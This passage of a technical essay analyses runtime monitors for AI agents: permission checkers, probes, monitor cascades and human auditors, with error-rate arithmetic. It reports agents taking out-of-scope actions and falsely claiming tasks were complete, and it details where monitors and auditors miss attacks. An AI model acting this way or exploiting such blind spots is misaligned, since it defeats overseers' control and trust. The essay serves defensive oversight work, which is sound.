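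Adding the examples to the rule definitions raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2% for Jev 1.14, a fast model that returns probabilities instead of text, and cut its false positive rate from 2.5% to 0.8%. Small error rates add up because the model checks each action against every rule. It wrongly flagged 30.6% of harmless actions under at least one rule with definitions alone, and 4.8% with the examples. At $0.46 per thousand requests, checking the running example's million daily actions would cost $460 a day.

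On one of the other two models, Clef Flash, recall rose from 54% to 80% and the false positive rate rose from 0.46% to 0.70%. Lowering the threshold could also raise both rates, but it could not raise recall this much with so small an increase in false positives. Under the normal model, d′ rose from 2.7 to 3.3.

Better rules mattered more than the choice of model in some of Beno's comparisons. When the rules contained only definitions, a model called Clef had a recall of 74.5%. Adding examples raised its recall to 96.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.38%. Both figures were better than any of the 23 models achieved without examples. The models also did more than match words. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, the recall of the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, though six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points.

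Beno's company is developing a product of this kind, and the study has the same weakness as the work by Yang and colleagues. The labels follow a detailed rulebook, but the short definitions leave out that detail, so some of the "misses" without examples may be reasonable readings of a vague rule. Vague rules also cause errors this way in practice.

Writing the rules down can also prevent attacks of this kind. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, Claude Code had ended 13 of the tasks with out-of-scope changes, Codex 54 and Qwen Code 24. Giving the rules to the monitor improves its discrimination, and giving them to the agent as well can lower the base rate of honest mistakes.

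Some of the remaining errors came from how a checker turned its judgement into a decision. Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In the second run with rules, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, yet approved 16 of those 76, usually on the grounds that any damage would be small or reversible. Blocking every action with a low authorisation rating would have cut the miss rate from 26% to 7%, but this change of threshold might also block more authorised actions.

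### More context

Context helps when it contains the fact that separates an attack from ordinary work. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request is the same but only one version is authorised. Without information about who had authorised what, ten leading models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and made the right decision on both in only 5.8%. Even a very capable model can do little better than treat the two versions alike when it has so little to tell them apart.

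In the permission-checker study, the effect of context depended on whether the models also had the rules. Under the common procedure, Yang and colleagues first added the results returned by the agent's tools, then the current owner and status of each item. Without the rules, the average miss rate was 58% with neither addition and 59% with both, while false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Discrimination improved modestly, from a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.8. Models differed widely, with misses falling from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rising from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

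Once the rules were in place, the same context helped much more. The rules alone had brought the miss rate down to 9%. Tool results reduced it to 2%, and the details of each item to 1%. For example, a monitor needs both a rule about ownership and the owner's name to reliably recognize an out-of-scope job cancellation. The command to cancel a job contains only an identification number, and the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. With the rules but no tool results, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations because they could not see whose job it was. With both, they missed 4%.

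More text can also make a monitor worse. When Anthropic let its checker read the agent's messages and the tool results, performance on the real overeager actions fell. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict. A version that read only the agent's actions missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for. Anthropic chose a version that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. By contrast, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors detected much less from a model's actions alone than when they could also read its reasoning. In several of those cases, the final answers left out evidence that was in the reasoning.

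Anthropic later gave its checker a different kind of context: whether a code repository is public, what unsaved work it holds, and explicit rules about where data may go. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on an outside company's tests then fell from 12% to 7%. The tests included cases Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not just from fitting the checker to known cases.

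Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this change, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better separating attacks from ordinary work. An earlier version of the checker blocked 0.4% of benign actions. Under the normal model, lowering the threshold from that point could reduce misses by the same amount while raising false positives to about 0.9%. On the unseen cases, however, the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. Lowering the threshold alone would not cause new misses, apart from random variation, so this is a small sign that the scores themselves changed.

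An action's effects are a more direct kind of context. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records its effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. A language model reads a short report of these effects and approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the workspace to its earlier state.

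Wu and colleagues made 102 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same request and command, but the command runs a harmful program in one and a harmless program in the other. Monitors that judge only the text tend to treat the two alike. One blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones, so its d′ was zero.

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
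|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the dialogue reduced harm but blocked more harmless tasks, much as a lower threshold would. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm further but didn't make it better at recognising harmless tasks. Only the observed effects sharply reduced both kinds of error. With them, the system blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands, which implies a d′ of about 3.3. Observing the effects added only roughly half a second per approved command and a fifth of a cent per task.

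A weaker approving model gained less from the effects report. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. These pairs also suit the method ideally, because their text reveals so little. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this method, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. The method works only for actions whose effects a developer can contain and undo.

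*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in code review. A model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code than when it read only the changed lines. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

### A better question

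A monitor that has all the evidence can still miss attacks if it is asked to judge the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues ran two monitors that used the same model and read the same conversation. One judged the intent of the conversation's tasks, and the other judged the agent's latest action. On cases where a tool's output contained planted instructions, the intent monitor had an AUC of 0.52 and the action monitor 0.985. The best monitor in the comparison, which picks out relevant passages before scoring them, reached 0.99.

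The difference comes from the benign cases, which also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them. A monitor that reacts to the planted instructions gives high scores to both attacks and benign cases, and no threshold brought the first monitor's false positive rate below 63%. Judging the agent's action helps separate the two groups because the agent follows the planted instructions only in the attacks.

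The new question only slightly weakened detection of the benchmark's other kind of misuse, where the harmful request comes from the user. AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.952. In terms of d′, the monitor gained about 3.0 on planted instructions and lost about 0.1 on user misuse. Once the monitor was asked to judge the action, context helped it detect planted instructions too. Its AUC was 0.985 when it saw the whole conversation, compared with 0.921 when it saw only the current message.

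Even with the new wording, when an agent refused a harmful request as soon as it could, monitors that were supposed to judge its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals on most models. They seem to have still been reacting partly to the conversation's topic.

### More training examples

A monitor can learn from labelled examples which signals are reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report a task as complete when it isn't. On customer-service tasks, none of the five language models tested as judges exceeded an AUC of 0.65, even with five different prompts and the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on the words in labelled records reached 0.83. On a second benchmark, the best judge had an AUC of 0.54 and the trained classifier 0.95. At the same number of flags, the trained classifiers found four to eight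 times as many false reports as the judges.

The judges went wrong because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success, and false reports often end that way too. Labelled cases corrected this error, while a stronger model or a longer prompt did not. Advani had 616 false reports to learn from on the first benchmark and 1,425 on the second, but a developer whose system rarely attacks anything may have only a few examples.

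An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

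For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised average AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. Developers can make use of this because benign actions are the one kind of example they have in abundance. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUC almost disappeared. The benefit was also less clear on unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tried the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points.

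They also used a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positive examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling them with real ones, but raised AUC by only 0.026. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer examples. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and subtle attacks may require many more examples.

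Generated examples of harmless behaviour can also help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on text generated from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. Including the harmless text improved the filters' robustness by more than 40%, probably because it gave them a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that one version blocked too often and adding them to the list for the next version.

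## Cheap monitors that pass suspicious cases to stronger ones

Many changes that help a monitor recognise attacks, such as a stronger model or more context, also make each action more expensive to score. A cascade avoids most of this expense by having a cheap monitor score every action and pass the suspicious ones to a stronger monitor, which selects the actions that people will audit.

### Two thresholds

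The cheap monitor gets a low threshold for flagging. It can flag 10% or 20% of all actions, because a false alarm at this stage only leads to a second check by the stronger monitor. The threshold has to be low because any attack that the cheap monitor clears never reaches the stronger one. The stronger monitor then scores the flagged actions, and the developer sets its threshold so that the remaining flags fit the audit budget.

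Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the cheap monitor, and R₂ and F₂ those of the stronger monitor on the actions it receives. People audit an action only if both monitors flag it, so for the whole cascade

recall = R₁ × R₂

false positive rate = F₁ × F₂.

If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per action, the stronger one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share s of all actions, then

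cost per action = c₁ + s × c₂.

When attacks are rare, s is almost the same as F₁. Running the stronger monitor on everything would cost c₂ per action, so the cascade is cheaper only if 1 − s, the share of cases the cheap monitor settles, is greater than c₁/c₂, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains. For example, a cheap monitor that costs a third as much as the stronger one has to settle more than a third of the cases.

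Suppose the developer in the running example keeps the monitor with an AUC of 0.75 and adds a stronger one that has an AUC of 0.92 (a d′ of 2) and costs $1 per action. People still audit 10,000 actions a day. The table assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated.

| Share passed to the stronger monitor | Attacks passed on per day | Attacks caught per day | Cost of second looks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
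| 5% | 2.4 | 2.1 | $50,000 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.8 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 3.5 | $200,000 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 4.0 | $500,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 3.7 | $1,000,000 |

The cheap monitor alone catches 0.85 attacks a day with the same number of audits. If it passes 20% of actions to the stronger monitor, the cascade catches about four times as many attacks, and the daily net value rises from $0.65 million to $3.08 million. Choosing the best threshold for the cheap monitor alone brought in $1.73 million and took 114,000 audits a day.

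A cascade combines a better threshold with better discrimination. The lenient threshold raises the weak monitor's recall from 8.5% to 54%, but it also flags 200,000 actions a day when auditors have time for 10,000. If auditors picked 10,000 of those at random, they would catch 0.27 attacks a day, fewer than with the stricter threshold. They need the stronger monitor to pick out the 10,000 most suspicious, and the weak monitor cuts the stronger one's workload by four-fifths.

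In the table, passing half the actions to the stronger monitor catches more attacks than passing all of them. The cheap monitor captures some information that the stronger one misses, so it removes many benign actions that the stronger one would have flagged, but only a few attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found the same effect with filters for questions about biological weapons. Some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone, which the researchers also attributed to uncorrelated errors. The best cascades used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, with little loss of performance.

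### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Developers often know a monitor's error rates only from a test on all kinds of actions. If they use those rates as R₂ and F₂ in the formulas, they assume that the stronger monitor does as well on the cases passed to it as it did on the test. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of cases are genuine, the first check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the second has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%. Under this assumption, precision rises from 14% after the first check to 57% after both. The paper also warns that two checks built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. A second check that always repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing.

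The corrected formulas appear in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which compares tests for a disease of sheep:

recall = R₁R₂ + A

false positive rate = F₁F₂ + B.

R₂ and F₂ are the stronger monitor's rates on all actions. A is the share of attacks that both monitors flag beyond what unrelated errors would produce, and B is the same for benign actions. B can easily be larger than F₁F₂.

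Repeated bowel cancer tests can share many more false alarms than they would if their errors were unrelated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on patients with symptoms who took the FIT twice. Of the 1,299 who did not have cancer, 9.9% tested positive the first time and 8.5% the second. If the errors were unrelated, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A second FIT would therefore have cleared about half of the first test's false alarms, compared with more than 90% if the errors were unrelated. This is probably because some people bleed persistently for reasons other than cancer.

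Overlap in the attacks that both monitors catch offsets part of the damage from shared false alarms. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second has a higher recall among people who tested positive on the first. Similarly, attacks that are obvious to the cheap monitor are also obvious to the stronger one, so the stronger one misses fewer of the attacks it receives.

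Suppose the two scores in the running example have a correlation of 0.5 among attacks and 0.5 among benign actions. If the cheap monitor passes on 20% of actions, the cascade catches 3.1 attacks a day instead of 3.5. If it passes on 50%, the cascade catches 3.6 instead of 4.0, slightly fewer than the stronger monitor would catch alone. Moderate correlation therefore removes the bonus from combining two sources of information but leaves most of the cost saving.

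Tests of language models as judges found a much stronger overlap in errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev, the fast model from Beno's study of coding rules, and three language models that cost 16 to 325 times as much grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On answers where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were unrelated. Cascades from Jev to a language model saved money, but even with ideal thresholds they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies did no better as the second stage.

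Some of those "errors" may be disagreements with doubtful human labels that any sensible judge would share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) has a similar limitation. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item, but the items may just be hard for every model. The cause hardly matters for a cascade, because the stronger monitor's review is wasted on any action that both monitors misjudge.

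A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same sample of ordinary work and counting how many of the cheap monitor's false alarms the stronger one clears. Benign actions are plentiful, so this is much easier than measuring recall. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly ask researchers to publish the joint results of two tests, because separate error rates aren't enough to predict how the pair will perform.

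### Claude Code's two-stage checker

The permission checker in Claude Code is a cascade, and Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026. Simple rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder. Everything else goes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If its answer is to block, the same model reads the same text again, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The second reading needs less compute because the system has stored its processing of nearly all the text.

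| | Benign actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, reducing them from about 850 to 40 in a sample of 10,000 actions. It also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. Because the cascade flags an action only when both stages do, the second stage can add misses but can't remove any.

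A stricter threshold on the fast filter would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more overeager actions than the cascade did. Under the normal model, d′ is about 2.9 for the filter alone and 3.6 for the two stages together. Tightening the filter until it blocked only 0.4% of benign actions would have raised its miss rate to about 41%, compared with 17% for the cascade. The reasoning step therefore seems to have improved discrimination, even though both stages use the same model. The estimate is rough because the test had only 52 real overeager actions, and the cascade's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

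Whether the careful check is worth the extra misses depends on how much a false alarm costs. Suppose a monitor with these error rates watched the running example's million actions. Each day, the fast filter alone would send auditors about 85,000 actions and the cascade about 4,000, but the cascade would miss roughly one more attack. Auditing the other 81,000 actions would cost $1.62 million, or about $1.56 million for each additional attack caught. The careful check is therefore worth using if catching an attack saves $1 million. If it saves $2 million, the developer should have the careful check send more actions to auditors, or audit everything the filter flags.

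In Claude Code, a false alarm costs much less than a $20 audit, since the agent learns why the system blocked the action and usually finds another way. But the system stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Without the second stage, the checker would interrupt agents that work unattended for hours so often that people would switch it off.

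### Probes as the first stage

According to the cost formula, once the cheap monitor settles most cases, it accounts for most of the cascade's remaining cost because it has to score every case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows this in two steps.

Anthropic began with a single classifier that read each reply together with the request it answered. It then built a cascade whose first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Computing cost fell 5.4-fold. A newer second-stage model and a more efficient system accounted for about a threefold reduction, so the cascade contributed a factor of roughly two. That is close to what the formula predicts, since one-third plus 10% is 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.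 The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

Anthropic next replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses internal activity that the model already produces while answering the user. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and compute use fell by another factor of eight. The formula again gives almost exactly that result, because 5.5% is about an eighth of 43%. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.

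False alarms also became rare. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, while Anthropic had reported 0.38% for its original system in 2025. The cascade doesn't explain the whole difference. In the newer paper's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests, the single classifier 0.038% and the cascade without a probe 0.036%. Adding the probe meant the system needed much less compute but slightly increased refusals.

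Detection does not seem to have worsened. Testers hired to look for serious failures found about 0.009 per thousand attempts with the single classifier, the same with the first cascade and 0.005 with the probe. Those rates come from only two, five and one failures, which are too few to establish that the probe system is better.

The probe may help because its mistakes differ from the second-stage classifier's. On a set of test conversations, its scores correlated less with that classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the second-stage classifier also worked better than averaging the two classifiers, even though the probe takes far less compute. The final system therefore bases its decision on both scores, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier, whereas a simple cascade discards the probe's score once it passes a case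 on.

A probe can be a good first stage even when it would be a poor monitor alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe's recall was much higher at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable when a flag only sends the case to a stronger monitor. Under the normal model, its recall would be about 90% at a false positive rate of 20%.

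McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. These cascades consistently beat both the probe and the language model with the same amount of compute. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so it makes sense to choose cases near the median, where the probe is least certain. When attacks are rare, the median action is ordinary, so a developer should instead send the highest-scoring actions to the stronger monitor.

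Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, avoid the problem by setting two thresholds on a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Past the best point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error rate, as in the running example.

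The error rate in this comparison counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, which suits a service where attacks are rare. On that measure, the probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%, so the cascade had little room to improve. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

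### When a second look is worth more than an audit

An audit is also a second check, done by a person instead of a stronger monitor. The developer is therefore deciding whether to add the stronger monitor between the first monitor and the auditors, as a cheaper but less accurate check than an audit.

Passing 20% of actions to the stronger monitor costs $200,000 a day and raises the daily catch from 0.85 attacks to 3.5. Spending that $200,000 on 10,000 more audits would raise it only to 1.36. Catching 3.5 attacks with the cheap monitor alone would take about 79,000 more audits a day, costing $1.59 million. The stronger monitor is therefore the better purchase as long as it costs less than about $8 per action reviewed, or 40% of the price of an audit. If the monitors' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about $6.50.

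Most automated checks cost far less than that limit. *StepShield* (2026), which tests ways to catch agents that depart from their instructions, prices a check by a small language model at $0.0003 per step. The $20 spent on one audit would buy about 67,000 of these checks. Even a check that cost a thousand times more would be worth buying if it discriminated as well as the stronger monitor in the example. Price is an obstacle mainly when the second check requires a long investigation or when audits are quick.

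The cheap monitor must also pass the right cases to the stronger one. If it can't distinguish some kind of attack from benign actions, a threshold that flags 20% of benign actions will pass on only 20% of those attacks, and the stronger monitor can't recover the rest. As with the permission checkers that lacked the user's rules, the developer should then supply the missing information before buying a better second-stage monitor.

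The saving may also shrink as ordinary work changes. In StepShield, simple rules settled about 74% of steps, and raising the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps passed on only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Benign work therefore determines the cost, and a new kind that looks suspicious could raise it sharply. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends tracking the share of cases that each stage settles. It also notes that a cascade can be 25 times cheaper than its strongest model and still contain a stage that settles nothing.

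In *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) more than doubled recall over a naive baseline by better dividing a fixed budget between existing monitors and interventions.

A second stage is least useful when auditors already have time for everything the cheap monitor flags, because it can't add any catches and can only save audits. Suppose the cheap monitor keeps its 1% threshold and the stronger one checks those 10,000 actions for $10,000 a day. If the stronger monitor clears 80% of the benign ones, it saves $160,000 a day in audits but misses about 0.1 more attacks, worth $105,000. After paying for the stronger monitor, the developer gains $45,000 a day. If the developer tightens the stronger monitor's threshold until it clears 95%, it saves $190,000 but misses 0.3 more attacks, worth $307,000, which leaves the developer $127,000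 a day worse off than with no second stage.

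## The people who check the alarms

So far, the auditors in the running example have recognised every attack that reached them. Real auditors miss some, and an attack that an auditor clears does as much damage as one the monitor never flagged. If auditors catch a share A of the flagged attacks, then

overall recall = monitor's recall × A.

With a 1% budget, the monitor flags 8.5% of attacks. If auditors catch half of those, the two together stop only about 4% of all attacks.

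### Two imperfect auditors

If auditors catch only half of the flagged attacks, the best threshold changes as it would if each catch saved half as much. The likelihood-ratio rule then requires a ratio of 4 instead of 2, so the best audit budget falls from 11.4% to 2.7%. With that budget, the daily net value is $0.29 million, down from $1.73 million with perfect auditors. A developer who kept the 11.4% budget would lose $0.28 million a day.

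The other auditor is a fixed team of people who catch a smaller share of attacks as their workload grows. Suppose they catch 80% of flagged attacks at a 1% audit budget, and that this share drops by 15 percentage points each time the number of audits doubles. These rates are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| Audit budget | Attacks flagged per day | Caught by the 50% auditor | Net value | Caught by the overloaded auditor | Net value |
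|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.42 | $0.22 million | 0.68 | $0.48 million |
| 2% | 1.36 | 0.68 | $0.28 million | 0.88 | $0.48 million |
| 4% | 2.13 | 1.06 | $0.26 million | 1.06 | $0.26 million |
| 8% | 3.26 | 1.63 | $0.03 million | 1.14 | −$0.46 million |
| 16% | 4.84 | 2.42 | −$0.78 million | 0.97 | −$2.23 million |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 8% sends the overloaded auditors another 1.13 attacks a day, and they catch 0.40 more a day as a result. But they also become less careful with the 2.13 attacks they already received and catch 0.32 fewer of those. The extra 40,000 audits cost $800,000 and add a net 0.08 catches. Past 8%, more auditing catches fewer attacks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about people who approve AI agents' actions. It treats their attention as a limited resource and finds that sending them too many actions can reduce safety.

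When auditors make mistakes, improving the monitor and moving the threshold also no longer have nearly equal value. The next table gives the daily net value, before subtracting the cost of a better monitor, when the developer raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85, moves from a 1% audit budget to the best one, or does both.

| Auditor | Neither change | Threshold only | Monitor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
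| Catches everything | $0.65 million | $1.73 million | $1.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Catches half | $0.22 million | $0.29 million | $0.77 million | $1.15 million |
| Overloaded | $0.48 million | $0.50 million | $1.36 million | $1.42 million |

With either imperfect auditor, a better threshold adds less than $0.1 million a day, while a better monitor adds more than $0.5 million. A better monitor puts more attacks in the queue without making it longer.

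The developer could also invest in the auditors. At a 1% budget, raising their catch rate from 50% to 75% would add 0.21 catches a day, as much as raising the monitor's AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. That improvement would be worth up to $21 more per audit, about double the current price.

### Rare targets in visual search

The catch rate could fall as auditors get more alarms to check because they have to hurry, which a developer can avoid by hiring more auditors. It could also fall because attacks make up a smaller share of a longer queue, and hiring doesn't help with that.

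Psychologists have studied this second problem closely since Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published *Rare items often missed in visual searches* in 2005. In a typical experiment, people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and say whether it is there. The experimenters vary how often it appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

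Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained targets with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. Their thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between people, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, not statistically significant). So when targets are rare, searchers mostly move along their own ROC curves, missing more targets but usually raising fewer false alarms.

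The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. But they found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

Raising the threshold for rare targets is often sensible, and it follows from the likelihood-ratio rule when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. But for an auditor, a miss costs $1 million and a second look costs very little, so even a slight suspicion is worth following up.

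The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. An auditor who clears thousands of actions and never hears of a problem may likewise come to expect none.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Cancers remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of cases to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

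The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, so the threshold seemed to move in the expected direction. But under the normal model, a stricter threshold alone would have raised the miss rate only from 12% to about 17%. Discrimination may also have been worse in the clinic, with a d′ of 1.4 instead of 1.8, though 50 healthy mammograms are too few to be sure. The settings also differed in more than the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

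In the running example, only one flagged action in 12,000 is an attack, but few experiments use targets that appear less than 1% of the time. Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for illegal items, provides evidence from closer to that rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These are frequencies for individual items, so an auditor who often sees one kind of attack might still miss a kind that almost never appears.

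In the running example, attacks make up one in 12,000 items in the queue at a 1% budget and one in 33,000 at 16%. That difference is small compared with how far both shares are from the share in a laboratory experiment. The rarity of attacks is a reason to expect a low catch rate at every budget, but a steep decline between budgets, like the overloaded auditor's, would have to come mainly from the workload.

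### Wandering minds

The threshold is only part of the explanation. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of images. After a quarter of the images, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else.

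People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in several analyses minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, target rarity usually added little to their predictions. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, because the competing models often fitted almost equally well and two decades of research suggest that it does. They also gave participants no feedback after each answer, which may have kept the threshold shift small.

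Mind wandering increased false alarms as well as misses, so it made people worse at distinguishing real signals from noise. Telling auditors to be more suspicious would not fix that. Shorter shifts might, although Dewis and colleagues didn't test them.

### Adding known targets

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that looked most like a target, but that means picking something from every image. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

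Showing people more targets works better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback helped. That burst also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets through the work instead. Their 102 students searched 250 images without feedback, and 10% of the images contained a target. The students found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a target and gave feedback on those. A single block of 50 extra images, half with targets, worked about as well. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

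Later experiments in the same paper showed that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from feedback. But when students searched for two different letters, the improvement for each depended on how often that letter appeared among the extra targets. Test attacks would therefore need to resemble the real attacks a developer worries about.

Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software inserts images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners who spot one are then told it was a test. The main purposes are to train screeners and monitor their performance, but Becker and colleagues suggest the images may also help them find real threats.

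In the running example, adding about 100 test attacks a day to the 10,000 audits would raise the share of attacks in the queue from 0.0085% to about 1%. This would cost $2,000 a day, plus the work of writing the attacks. Matching the 25% share in the experiment with scattered targets would take about 3,300 test attacks a day and cost $67,000. If either raised the auditors' catch rate from 50% to 60%, the extra catches would save $85,000 a day. Nobody has shown that auditors of AI systems would improve that much, but adding 100 a day would cover its $2,000 cost if the catch rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

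### Approval fatigue

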